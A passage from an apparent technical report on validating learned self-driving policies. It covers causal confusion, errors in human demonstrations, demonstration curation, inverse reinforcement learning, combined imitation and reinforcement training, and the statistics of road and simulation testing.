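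A policy can also agree with its demonstrators for the wrong reason. Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In one minute of driving, recorded at ten images a second, the driver brakes twice. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the driver only in the first image after the driver starts braking, when the light is still off, and the first image after the driver stops braking, when it is still on. That is 4 errors in 600 images, or 99.3 per cent agreement.

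When this policy drives, the light is off, so the policy doesn't brake, which keeps the light off. The car drives into whatever is ahead of it. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light would predict braking equally well in them.

de Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this problem as "causal misidentification", and it is now usually called causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. A dashboard light is easy to cover, but the car's own recent motion can serve the same purpose. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common forms. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat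 its previous action.

In one possible example, Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open the car's motion over the previous two seconds as well as its present motion. Its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. They also suggest that PlanCNN drove better than the other learned planners because it received no information about the car's own motion.

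De Haan and colleagues proposed training policies for many assumptions about which inputs matter, then using targeted experiments to find the right assumption. The number of combinations doubles with each input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion. De Haan and colleagues tested the method only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the previous action, which makes the task easier and allows training from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead work out which inputs to hide by varying the state in which episodes start. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.

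Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation and argue that such failures come from distribution shift. The policy's actions affect its later inputs and lead it into states that the demonstrations don't cover. The brake-light example also fits this account. The recordings contain only two images in which the driver brakes while the light is off, but the policy's own driving would produce many images of an obstacle with the light off. Corrections collected with DAgger would label these images "brake", so the policy would have to rely on the obstacle instead of the light.

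One side of this disagreement would remove misleading inputs, and the other would collect data in more states. The disagreement matters less for validation than for choosing a remedy, because both sides expect a policy with this fault to pass an open-loop test and fail when it acts. The problem persists in current systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It calls the whole family of problems a "standing hazard", for which no fix has been shown to transfer between cases.

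### Tests of recovery

Engineers can still use an open-loop test to reject policies with little effort, provided the recordings include recoveries and the engineers report turns and stops separately. But the test can't show that a policy is safe to use. Running a policy in shadow mode, as researchers did with the AI Clinician, is also an open-loop test, even though the patients are new, because the doctors' decisions determine what happens next.

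In a closed-loop test, engineers should count violations of the safety requirements, as they would for a policy trained by reinforcement, rather than disagreements with the demonstrator. The episodes need to be as long as those in real use, because a policy that drifts slowly out of its lane could pass thousands of 15-second scenarios and still fail every few minutes. The test should also include the real vehicle's controller and delays, since both affect how errors grow.

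Engineers can test recovery by starting the car half a metre from the centre of its lane, pointing a few degrees the wrong way or travelling 10 km/h too fast, and by disturbing the steering during the drive. Most recoveries would go untested if every episode started from a normal position. Engineers then measure how often the car returns to a safe path, how long it takes and how far it strays first. If a deviation grows by 5 per cent per decision, it doubles in about 1.4 seconds at ten decisions a second and is more than 11 times as large after five seconds. A short test can therefore reveal this instability, but only if it disturbs the car in a direction in which deviations grow. Simchowitz and colleagues' example fails in a direction in which the demonstrations contain no corrections, so engineers should also disturb quantities that stay constant in the recordings.

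Contrastive tests, which change one input while the right action stays the same, can expose causal confusion. Engineers could switch the brake light on with an empty road ahead, switch it off in front of an obstacle, or start the car from rest at a clear junction, where a policy with the inertia problem would stay stopped. A test of an image classifier can end after one output, but here engineers should let the episode continue, because a wrong first action may lead to worse ones.

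If a policy fails these tests, its developers need training data from the states where it failed. They can disturb the vehicle while an expert drives and record the corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this kind of exploratory recording as a way to limit compounding errors. Adding noise to recorded states while keeping the original actions is not enough, because a car half a metre too far left would learn to steer as if it were in the centre. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds noise this way and notes that it widens coverage without showing how to recover.

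### The danger of collecting corrections on a live system

DAgger requires an unfinished policy to take control, and its earliest policies make the most mistakes. Bagnell explains that in the basic version, the system records the teacher's correction but doesn't carry it out. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle. A car in traffic would need somebody to take over before a mistake did any harm.

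Ross and colleagues let the expert make a random share of the decisions in early rounds to collect better data, not as a safety measure. If control is assigned at random ten times a second, with equal chances for the expert and the policy, the policy will have control for half a second without a break about every six seconds on average. A car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres in half a second.

It is safer to collect the first rounds of corrections in a simulator and then move to a closed track. Developers can also use the simulator to improve the imitator by reinforcement learning. On the road, a trained safety driver or a shield should be able to override the policy at any moment. Overrides protect people but limit the data, because the recordings end when the override begins. Developers still need the simulator to produce the more serious situations that would have followed.

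Collecting corrections on a live system therefore needs its own hazard analysis and safety case, which can't rely on the performance of a partly trained policy. Developers must show that the safety driver can react in time. This is harder if the driver also has to supply corrections while the policy is driving, so a second person could label the recordings afterwards instead.

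## What do learners take over from human demonstrators' errors and biases?

DAgger treats the expert's corrections as correct, but people who supervise a car often correct it badly. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai whose drivers had taken over from the automated system. Drivers may intervene too late, or when the car's plan was reasonable. A policy that copies them can learn to respond late or to abandon safe manoeuvres, so it may be unsafe even if it never drifts away from its demonstrators' behaviour.

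Demonstrations can mislead a learner in four ways:

- Demonstrators make mistakes and break rules, for instance by rolling through an occupied crossing.
- They may be an unrepresentative group. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that real driving data contain region-specific habits, which may be unsafe in another country.
- They rarely show emergencies or recoveries. If a child runs into the road once in 1,000 hours of driving, 2,000 hours of recordings have a 14 per cent chance of containing no such case.
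- They act on information the learner doesn't receive. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the learner's data are only visual.

Recording the same drivers for longer would help only with the shortage of emergencies.

### When agreement counts against safety

Suppose drivers fail to stop at a fraction $d$ of occupied crossings, and the policy's decision differs from theirs at a fraction $a$ of the same crossings. Each disagreement can undo at most one of the drivers' failures, so the policy's failure rate $v$ satisfies

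$$v \ge d - a$$

If drivers fail at 2 per cent of crossings and the safety requirement allows 0.1 per cent, a policy must disagree with the drivers at 1.9 per cent of crossings or more to meet the requirement. A policy that always stops agrees with them 98 per cent of the time, so an open-loop test would rank it below a perfect copy of the drivers, even though the copy fails 20 times as often as the requirement allows.

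The usual training objective doesn't correct demonstrators' errors and biases. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that learned planners' training objectives don't explicitly include traffic rules, so the planners obey rules only as far as the data lead them to, or because a later filter rejects illegal plans. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) adds that a recorded path doesn't identify the traffic light or stop line that made it correct. Its remedy is to train the policy to recognise these cues as well.

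### Half left, half right

Demonstrations can also mislead when every one of them is good. Suppose a box lies in the road, and half the drivers pass 2 metres to its left and half 2 metres to its right. Let $u$ be the car's sideways position, with the box at zero. A policy trained on squared error minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u+2)^2 = u^2 + 4$$

The loss is lowest at $u = 0$, where it is 4, compared with 8 for either safe path, so the policy drives into the box. More demonstrations would not change this. Absolute error is hardly better, because it gives the same loss to every position between the two paths, including the one that hits the box.

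The remedy is to let the model represent several possible actions. One way is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the probability of each action as a sum of bell curves:

$$p(u \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathcal{N}(u;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of curve $k$, $\sigma_k$ its width and $w_k$ its share of the probability. Training with the log loss puts one curve at each safe path. If both curves are 0.3 metres wide, driving at the box is about two billion times less likely than taking either path. The policy must then choose one path and keep to it, because if it chose again ten times a second, the choices could cancel out and the car could head back towards the box.

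Another way is to output several complete plans. Ren and colleagues' planner proposes 32 paths, each six seconds long, and follows the one it rates highest. During training, each recording adjusts only the path closest to it, so a recording of a driver going left doesn't shift a right-hand path towards the middle.

How a policy handles multiple actions also determines how the demonstrators' errors affect it. Suppose nine drivers in ten brake for a crossing by 20 km/h each second and the tenth doesn't brake at all. A policy trained with squared error learns the average, which is 18 km/h each second. From 60 km/h the car then needs 28 metres to stop instead of 25, so it overshoots on every approach. A policy that picks one action per approach at random, in the same proportions as the drivers, fails to brake one time in ten. A policy that always takes the most common action brakes correctly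 here, but it would never brake if most of the drivers didn't.

### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much demonstrators' skill affects the policies trained on their demonstrations. They studied eight robot-arm tasks, five simulated and three real. For the skill comparison, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators each recorded 50 demonstrations by controlling simulated arms remotely. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each pair's 100 demonstrations, for placing a can in a bin and for fitting a square nut onto a rod.

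| Task and type of policy | Inexperienced operators | Adequate operators | Experienced operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, plain cloning | 57% | 72% | 83% |
| Can, cloning with memory of earlier observations | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| Nut, plain cloning | 22% | 27% | 59% |
| Nut, cloning with memory | 39% | 45% | 66% |

Giving the learner memory nearly removed the effect of the demonstrators' skill on the easier task but not on the harder one. On the nut task, adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's lowered plain cloning's success rate from 59 to 47 per cent, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66 to 73 per cent. On data from several operators, replacing the mixture of actions with a single output cut the success rate by up to 58 per cent in relative terms, as expected from the example of the box.

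These rates are optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues used the simulator to test every version of the policy saved during each training run, then reported the best one. Choosing the last version, or the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, gave policies that were 10 to 100 per cent worse.

In another test, one operator recorded 100 successful placements of the can and 100 throws that missed the bin, from the same starting positions. Cloning copies failures as well as successes, and policies trained on all 200 demonstrations succeeded 64 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent with memory. Policies trained on 200 successful demonstrations from a proficient operator succeeded 95 per cent of the time, or 100 per cent with memory.

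### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

An obvious response is to remove the bad demonstrations. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven automatic quality scores on demonstrations of a simulated arm carrying an object to a goal. Bedi spoiled 40 per cent of them, either by adding disturbances such as shaking and early endings or by making the gripper drop the object on the way.

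| Demonstrations used for training | Success with shaky or shortened demonstrations | Success with dropped objects |
|---|---|---|
| All, including the faulty 40% | 55% | 36% |
| Those that the best filter kept | 71% | 48% |
| Those that a smoothness score kept | 70% | 27% |
| Clean ones only | 72% | 63% |

According to Bedi, shaking goes in all directions and averages out over many demonstrations, whereas a wrong action at a particular point doesn't. The smoothness score rated demonstrations with a dropped object above the clean ones. A similar score might well rate a driver who rolls through a crossing above one who stops. The study covers one simple task with three training runs per condition, and the two figures for clean demonstrations differ by nine points, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

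Smoothness can still help identify poor demonstrations when the fault is jerky movement. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their movements, and this improved policies trained on a mixture of expert and lay users' data, probably because clumsy users make more jerky movements than smooth but wrong ones.

A more direct method is to estimate how each demonstration affects the finished policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ as

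$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{dJ(\pi_\theta)}{d\epsilon}$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return and $\epsilon$ is a small extra weight on $\xi$ in training. They run the policy, record its successes and failures, and trace these back to the demonstrations that made its actions more likely. On standard simulated tasks, the selected data matched or beat data chosen for quality, even though human raters had judged the selected demonstrations to be worse.

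In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin in two-thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. A policy trained on demonstrations selected by influence succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. Filters based on quality didn't help, because lifting varied more between demonstrations and so scored worse. This is good evidence that the most consistent demonstrations aren't always the safest. But selecting by influence required test runs with the altered bin, so it repairs only weaknesses that a test has already exposed.

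Selecting demonstrations has limits even when it works. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates each demonstration's influence on held-out demonstrations instead of on the policy's own runs. On a real robot, this beat filters based on states and actions by up to 30 per cent. But if the held-out demonstrators share a fault, the method would favour recordings that contain it.

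*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) chooses recordings by how much each group improves a combined score for obeying driving rules. Its method outperformed other selection methods with up to 80 per cent less data. Selecting for rule compliance is closer to what a safety case needs than selecting for similarity to drivers, provided that a serious violation still shows in the combined score.

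Ren and colleagues revised drivers' takeover data instead of discarding it. They created alternatives by moving each driver's correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the car's own plans, then trained a model to score them. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover, it became the new training target. The data came from 11,162 takeovers, and the tests used reconstructions of real scenes. The deployed planner succeeded in 70.87 per cent of tests, a planner that copied the takeovers in 75.30 per cent, and one trained on the revised targets in 81.60 per cent.

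Learning from late corrections therefore still helped, and correcting them first helped more. But some of the shifted paths left the drivable area, so safety now depends partly on the scoring model, which needs its own validation.

### Information the learner doesn't have

Removing bad recordings can't help when the demonstrator acted correctly on information the learner lacks. Suppose a simulated expert drives past a van parked beside a crossing 100 times, and someone is hidden behind it on ten of those occasions. The expert knows the position of every pedestrian and brakes only on those ten. The learner can't detect the hidden person, so all 100 occasions look the same to it. If it copies how often the expert brakes, it brakes at random one time in ten and on average fails to brake for nine of the ten people. If it copies the most common action, it never brakes. A driver who can't see behind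 the van should slow down every time, but the expert doesn't demonstrate this.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) found this problem in the CARLA simulator, where the standard expert drivers react to hidden road users. The experts also know other vehicles' exact speeds and accelerations, which leads to what the researchers call "successful but dangerous demonstrations". The researchers took some of this information away from the expert and gave the learner clearer route instructions. The resulting policies achieved state-of-the-art closed-loop driving in CARLA.

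Human drivers can hear, so developers may need to add a microphone to a car that learns from them. To find out whether they do, they can draw a diagram of which variables influence which. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test on such diagrams that determines whether imitation is possible from the recorded variables. The result depends on the diagram being correct, which engineers have to justify.

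Memory sometimes makes up for missing information. For example, a policy can infer that a road is slippery from how the car responded to earlier braking. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that learners with access to the history can eventually match the expert's average performance under three conditions: they practise in the environment, they can recover from early mistakes, and the history reveals what was hidden. The third condition is not met when a pedestrian stays behind the van until the last moment.

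*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates influences that only the expert can see from those hidden from both the expert and the learner. For example, a gust that moves both the steering wheel and the car without the expert noticing leaves a false pattern in the recordings. The learner should ignore this pattern but try to infer whatever the expert could see.

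### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid copying a demonstrator's faults by inferring the demonstrator's goals. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of an expert who drives across a city as fast as possible. Cloning teaches the system to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help it at junctions the expert never reached. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the system could then use that preference to plan new routes.

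A common version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(x,u) = w^{\top}\phi(x,u)$, where $\phi$ lists measurable quantities such as speed and distance to pedestrians. If $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$, the expected return is $w^{\top}\mu(\pi)$. An expert policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal must satisfy

$$w^{\top}\mu(\pi^*) \ge w^{\top}\mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

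Many weights satisfy this, including all zeros, which make every policy equally good. To resolve this ambiguity, maximum-margin methods choose weights that make the expert clearly better than the alternatives, while maximum-entropy methods make the fewest extra assumptions about how the expert behaves.

Apprenticeship learning does not need to find the true reward weights. It looks for a policy whose feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, which guarantees a return within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's for any weight vector of length at most 1. This guarantee is useful if the features include everything that matters, but it only ensures that the policy is about as good as the demonstrator, which is not enough if the demonstrator is unsafe.

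To do better, the method has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Suppose a driver never slows down for a blind crossing. Slowing down carries a 5-point penalty for delay, and the true chance of hitting someone is 1 in 1,000. If the driver knows this, the penalty they assign to a collision must be less than 5,000 points. If they believe the chance is one in a million, that penalty could be nearly 5 million. Both explanations predict the same driving. Many methods allow for random mistakes, but a driver who misjudges the risk makes the same mistake every time, so these methods would infer that the driver cares little about pedestrians.

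*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi$, biases included, so that $p(R) = \pi$. It shows that the problem is general, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A driver who stops for pedestrians may want to protect them and plan well, want to hit them and always choose the worst way of doing so, or have no goals and simply behave this way.

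Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and an explanation without goals is among the shortest. More observation doesn't help, since the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves. The result depends on a reasonable choice of language for measuring simplicity, and they argue but do not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex.

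They conclude that the method needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or reasoning, which observation alone can't supply. They don't consider this hopeless, because people often agree about one another's goals and so must share such assumptions. Engineers can safely assume that drivers don't want to hit anyone, so the absurd explanations matter little in practice. The blind crossing is a more serious problem, because an assumption about how well drivers judge risk can change the inferred penalty a thousandfold. That assumption therefore belongs in the safety case, with separate evidence for it, such as drivers' own estimates of the risk.

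### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Another approach is to collect information that behaviour alone doesn't contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, rank demonstrations from worst to best and train a network to predict a reward for each state, so that higher-ranked demonstrations get larger totals. They use the same formula as for reward models trained on human comparisons, with the sum of the predicted rewards along a demonstration as its score. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would give every demonstration the same total. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the predicted reward. If better demonstrations have more of some quality, the policy can learn to show more of it than any demonstrator did.

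The researchers tested this on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of them. In Breakout, it scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. When the demonstrations came from human novices, the policy beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

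Those rankings came from the true game scores, which nobody has for driving. When paid workers ranked the programs' demonstrations instead, they got 63 to 88 per cent of pairs right, and the policy still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. This suggests the method can tolerate some noise in the rankings, but if the workers all misjudged the same risk, their rankings would bias the policy in a way that random errors don't.

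A learner trained on ranked demonstrations can do better than its demonstrators, but it may do so by unexpected means. In Q\*bert, the predicted reward matched the true score poorly, and the policy got its high score from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained. A driving policy trained this way needs the same evidence as any other policy trained by reinforcement learning. Rankings also can't show which behaviour is better when every demonstrator does the same thing. If no driver slowed down for a blind crossing, no ranking of their trips would show that slowing was better.

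### What to ask of a demonstration set

A validator should first find out who the demonstrators were and how many took part, as well as how many hours they recorded. If one driver in 20 handles crossings in some unusual way, a group of 20 drivers has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them, however long each one drives. Developers should report how they recruited the demonstrators and how skilled they were, and separately test policies trained on different groups, as Mandlekar and colleagues did.

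The conditions of recording matter as much. The validator needs a record of the places, weather, traffic and vehicles to compare with the operational design domain. The record should also state whether the drivers knew they were being recorded, and whether they drove throughout or took over from a machine, because people tend to take over late.

Someone other than the demonstrators should check the recorded demonstrations against each safety requirement. A trip that ended without a collision may still include a near miss. If drivers failed to stop at 60 of 3,000 occupied crossings, a policy that imitates them faithfully will fail to stop at about 2 per cent of similar crossings. Developers can remove or correct those 60 recordings, but they still need closed-loop tests to show that the policy stops.

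Developers need two lists to find what is missing from the recordings. The first counts the recorded responses, including recoveries, to each hazard in the hazard analysis. The second compares everything the demonstrators could see, hear or feel with what the car recorded. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that imperfect logging can hide information that the expert had, so the second list should also include any sensor that failed for part of the recording. Developers should also keep every demonstration that a quality filter removed, because an emergency swerve looks unusual and jerky, and a filter may well discard the few emergencies that the drivers recorded.

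## Can testing the whole system settle what each method leaves open?

A self-driving car often combines all three kinds of learning. A supervised network detects other road users, a policy copied from human drivers chooses how the car moves, and reinforcement learning improves that policy in situations the drivers' examples don't cover. Each method can make up for some faults of the others, but the finished car may still have gaps from all three. One response is to test the whole car instead of judging each part separately.

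### Adding reinforcement to imitation

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Google tried such a combination on a large scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, as recorded by the cars' perception system. They cut the recordings into 10-second segments, 6.4 million of them for training, and never split one vehicle's driving on one day between the training and test data. The policy then learned from the sum of two objectives:

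$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t,u_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected return, the second favours agreement with the drivers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Where demonstrations are plentiful, both terms guide the policy. In unfamiliar situations, the policy depends mostly on the reward. Since the policy learns normal driving by imitation, the reward only has to penalise coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

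To find hard test cases, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them in simulation. All four policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments. The table shows the share of segments in which each policy hit something or left the road.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
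|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitators. Across all segments it failed slightly more often than that imitator, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered 12 per cent less distance than the human drivers, which gave it fewer chances to crash. Reinforcement learning therefore helped where demonstrations were scarce, but there is no evidence that it made ordinary driving safer.

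The simulator replayed the recorded movements of other road users, so they couldn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined policy by cause. In 15 of them, another road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 of the imitator's 40 failures. Some of these collisions would not have happened if the other drivers had been able to brake. Others might still have happened, because cars that slow unexpectedly do get hit from behind. The test provides no way to distinguish between the two.

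The reward also has faults. A car touching another vehicle loses 1 point per time step, while a car one metre off the road loses 2, so other things being equal, the reward favours a collision over swerving onto an empty verge. It also ignores impact speed. Imitation may hide these faults in everyday traffic, since human drivers rarely face that choice, but the policy depends most on the reward in emergencies.

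Lu and colleagues wanted later work to use traffic that reacts and to make safety an explicit constraint. Ren and colleagues' planner, a more recent combined design, learns from drivers' takeovers after a second learned model has revised some of them.

### Why evidence for the parts doesn't add up

Suppose a pedestrian detector meets its requirement of missing a person in no more than one frame in five, and a braking policy always stops in time when tested with perfect information. If the policy releases the brake whenever the detector misses the person, the car may brake for only four-fifths of the approach. This has the same effect as weakening the brakes by a fifth, so a car travelling at 60 km/h that starts braking 25 metres before the crossing reaches it at 27 km/h, even though both components passed their tests.

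Backup systems can also fail together, as the freight trains' cameras could in fog. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that even two versions of a program built independently by separate teams can fail together, because an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and so more likely to make the other fail too. Suppose a detector and a separate emergency brake each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, always in the darkest tenth of encounters, where each therefore misses 10 per cent. Even if their misses in the dark are independent, both miss the same person once in 1,000 encounters overall, compared with once in 10,000 if their misses were independent across all encounters.

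Each component's evidence also applies only while the car is inside its operational design domain. The National Academies committee points out that a car may have to check this with learned sensing, for instance to detect fog. Fog that makes the detector fail could then also cause the failure of the check meant to stop the car from relying on the detector.

Some safe behaviour appears only in the whole car. If the camera network can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until it can. A test of the network on fixed images would record only the error.

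A developer's good record adds some confidence, but not much. If all of a developer's $n$ earlier systems met their safety targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini give the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of meeting its own. After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will miss its target. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones.

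### How many miles would be enough?

Testing the whole car on the road avoids the problem of combining evidence, but deaths are so rare per mile that the distances become enormous. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure rule to that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

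A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Even a car that was twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing the original 275 million miles without a death.

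That distance shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. To show that it is better, let $\lambda_0$ be the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ the car's. The distance needed is about

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The first number in the bracket means the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring the car safer, and the second means a car that really is safer has an 80 per cent chance of passing. Testing a car with 20 per cent fewer deaths would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the car had only 5 per cent fewer deaths, the test would take 215 billion miles.

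| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is fair for a car far safer than human drivers, because such a car would cause few deaths during the test. It hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because the fleet would cause about 99 deaths over that distance. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on the Gaussian distribution.

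Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because of better vehicles. A test that takes decades could end up comparing the car with an outdated human rate.

### One failure in a billion hours

Human drivers on American roads have about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours, about 270 times stricter. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the limit is not excessive.

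Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a test without failures reveals about software that must meet such a limit. Let $T$ be the time until the next failure and $t_0$ the hours of testing so far. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, then

$$\Pr(T > t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ describe what the engineers believed before the test. For engineers who start with no knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini set $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without a failure is then exactly one half. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first, or about 114,000 years.

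Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that knowledge. With $a = 1$, the median time to failure is $b + t_0$. Engineers who want a median of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must believe before testing that the median is 999,000 hours.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

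In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted from whether enough tests could be run to whether the software that runs them and judges the results could be trusted.

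Choosing between engineering practices requires some judgment of probabilities, because it depends on which practice leads to fewer accidents. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect would rather insist on better practice than assign probabilities to design faults, which they think invites self-delusion. The more practical response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let anyone claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

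### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can skip millions of uneventful miles and concentrate on the dangerous ones. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings the main validation methods into one framework, from sampling to formal proofs about which states a system can reach. Many of the sampling methods treat the system as a black box, so they work on a learned policy without anyone having to understand its parameters.

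Let $X$ be the list of disturbances in one simulated drive, such as a pedestrian's movements and the camera's errors, and let $p(X)$ be the probability of that list in real use. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three tasks:

- Falsification looks for any $X$ that makes the system fail.
- Most likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest $p(X)$.
- Failure probability estimation works out how likely it is that any failure happens at all.

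Falsification alone can produce useless results. A search may find that the car hits a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a van and then turns back, which might happen once in ten billion encounters. Engineers would rather know about a more likely case, such as a person who hesitates at the kerb just as the detector loses track of them.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* searches for the second kind of failure by using reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the disturbances. The adversary receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. The method needs a sensible definition of failure. If every contact counts, the adversary may keep producing cases where pedestrians walk into the side of a stopped car.

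Finding a failure doesn't reveal how often it happens. Importance sampling estimates that by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, $q$, in which failures are common, and correcting for the change:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\,\frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}, \qquad X_i \sim q$$

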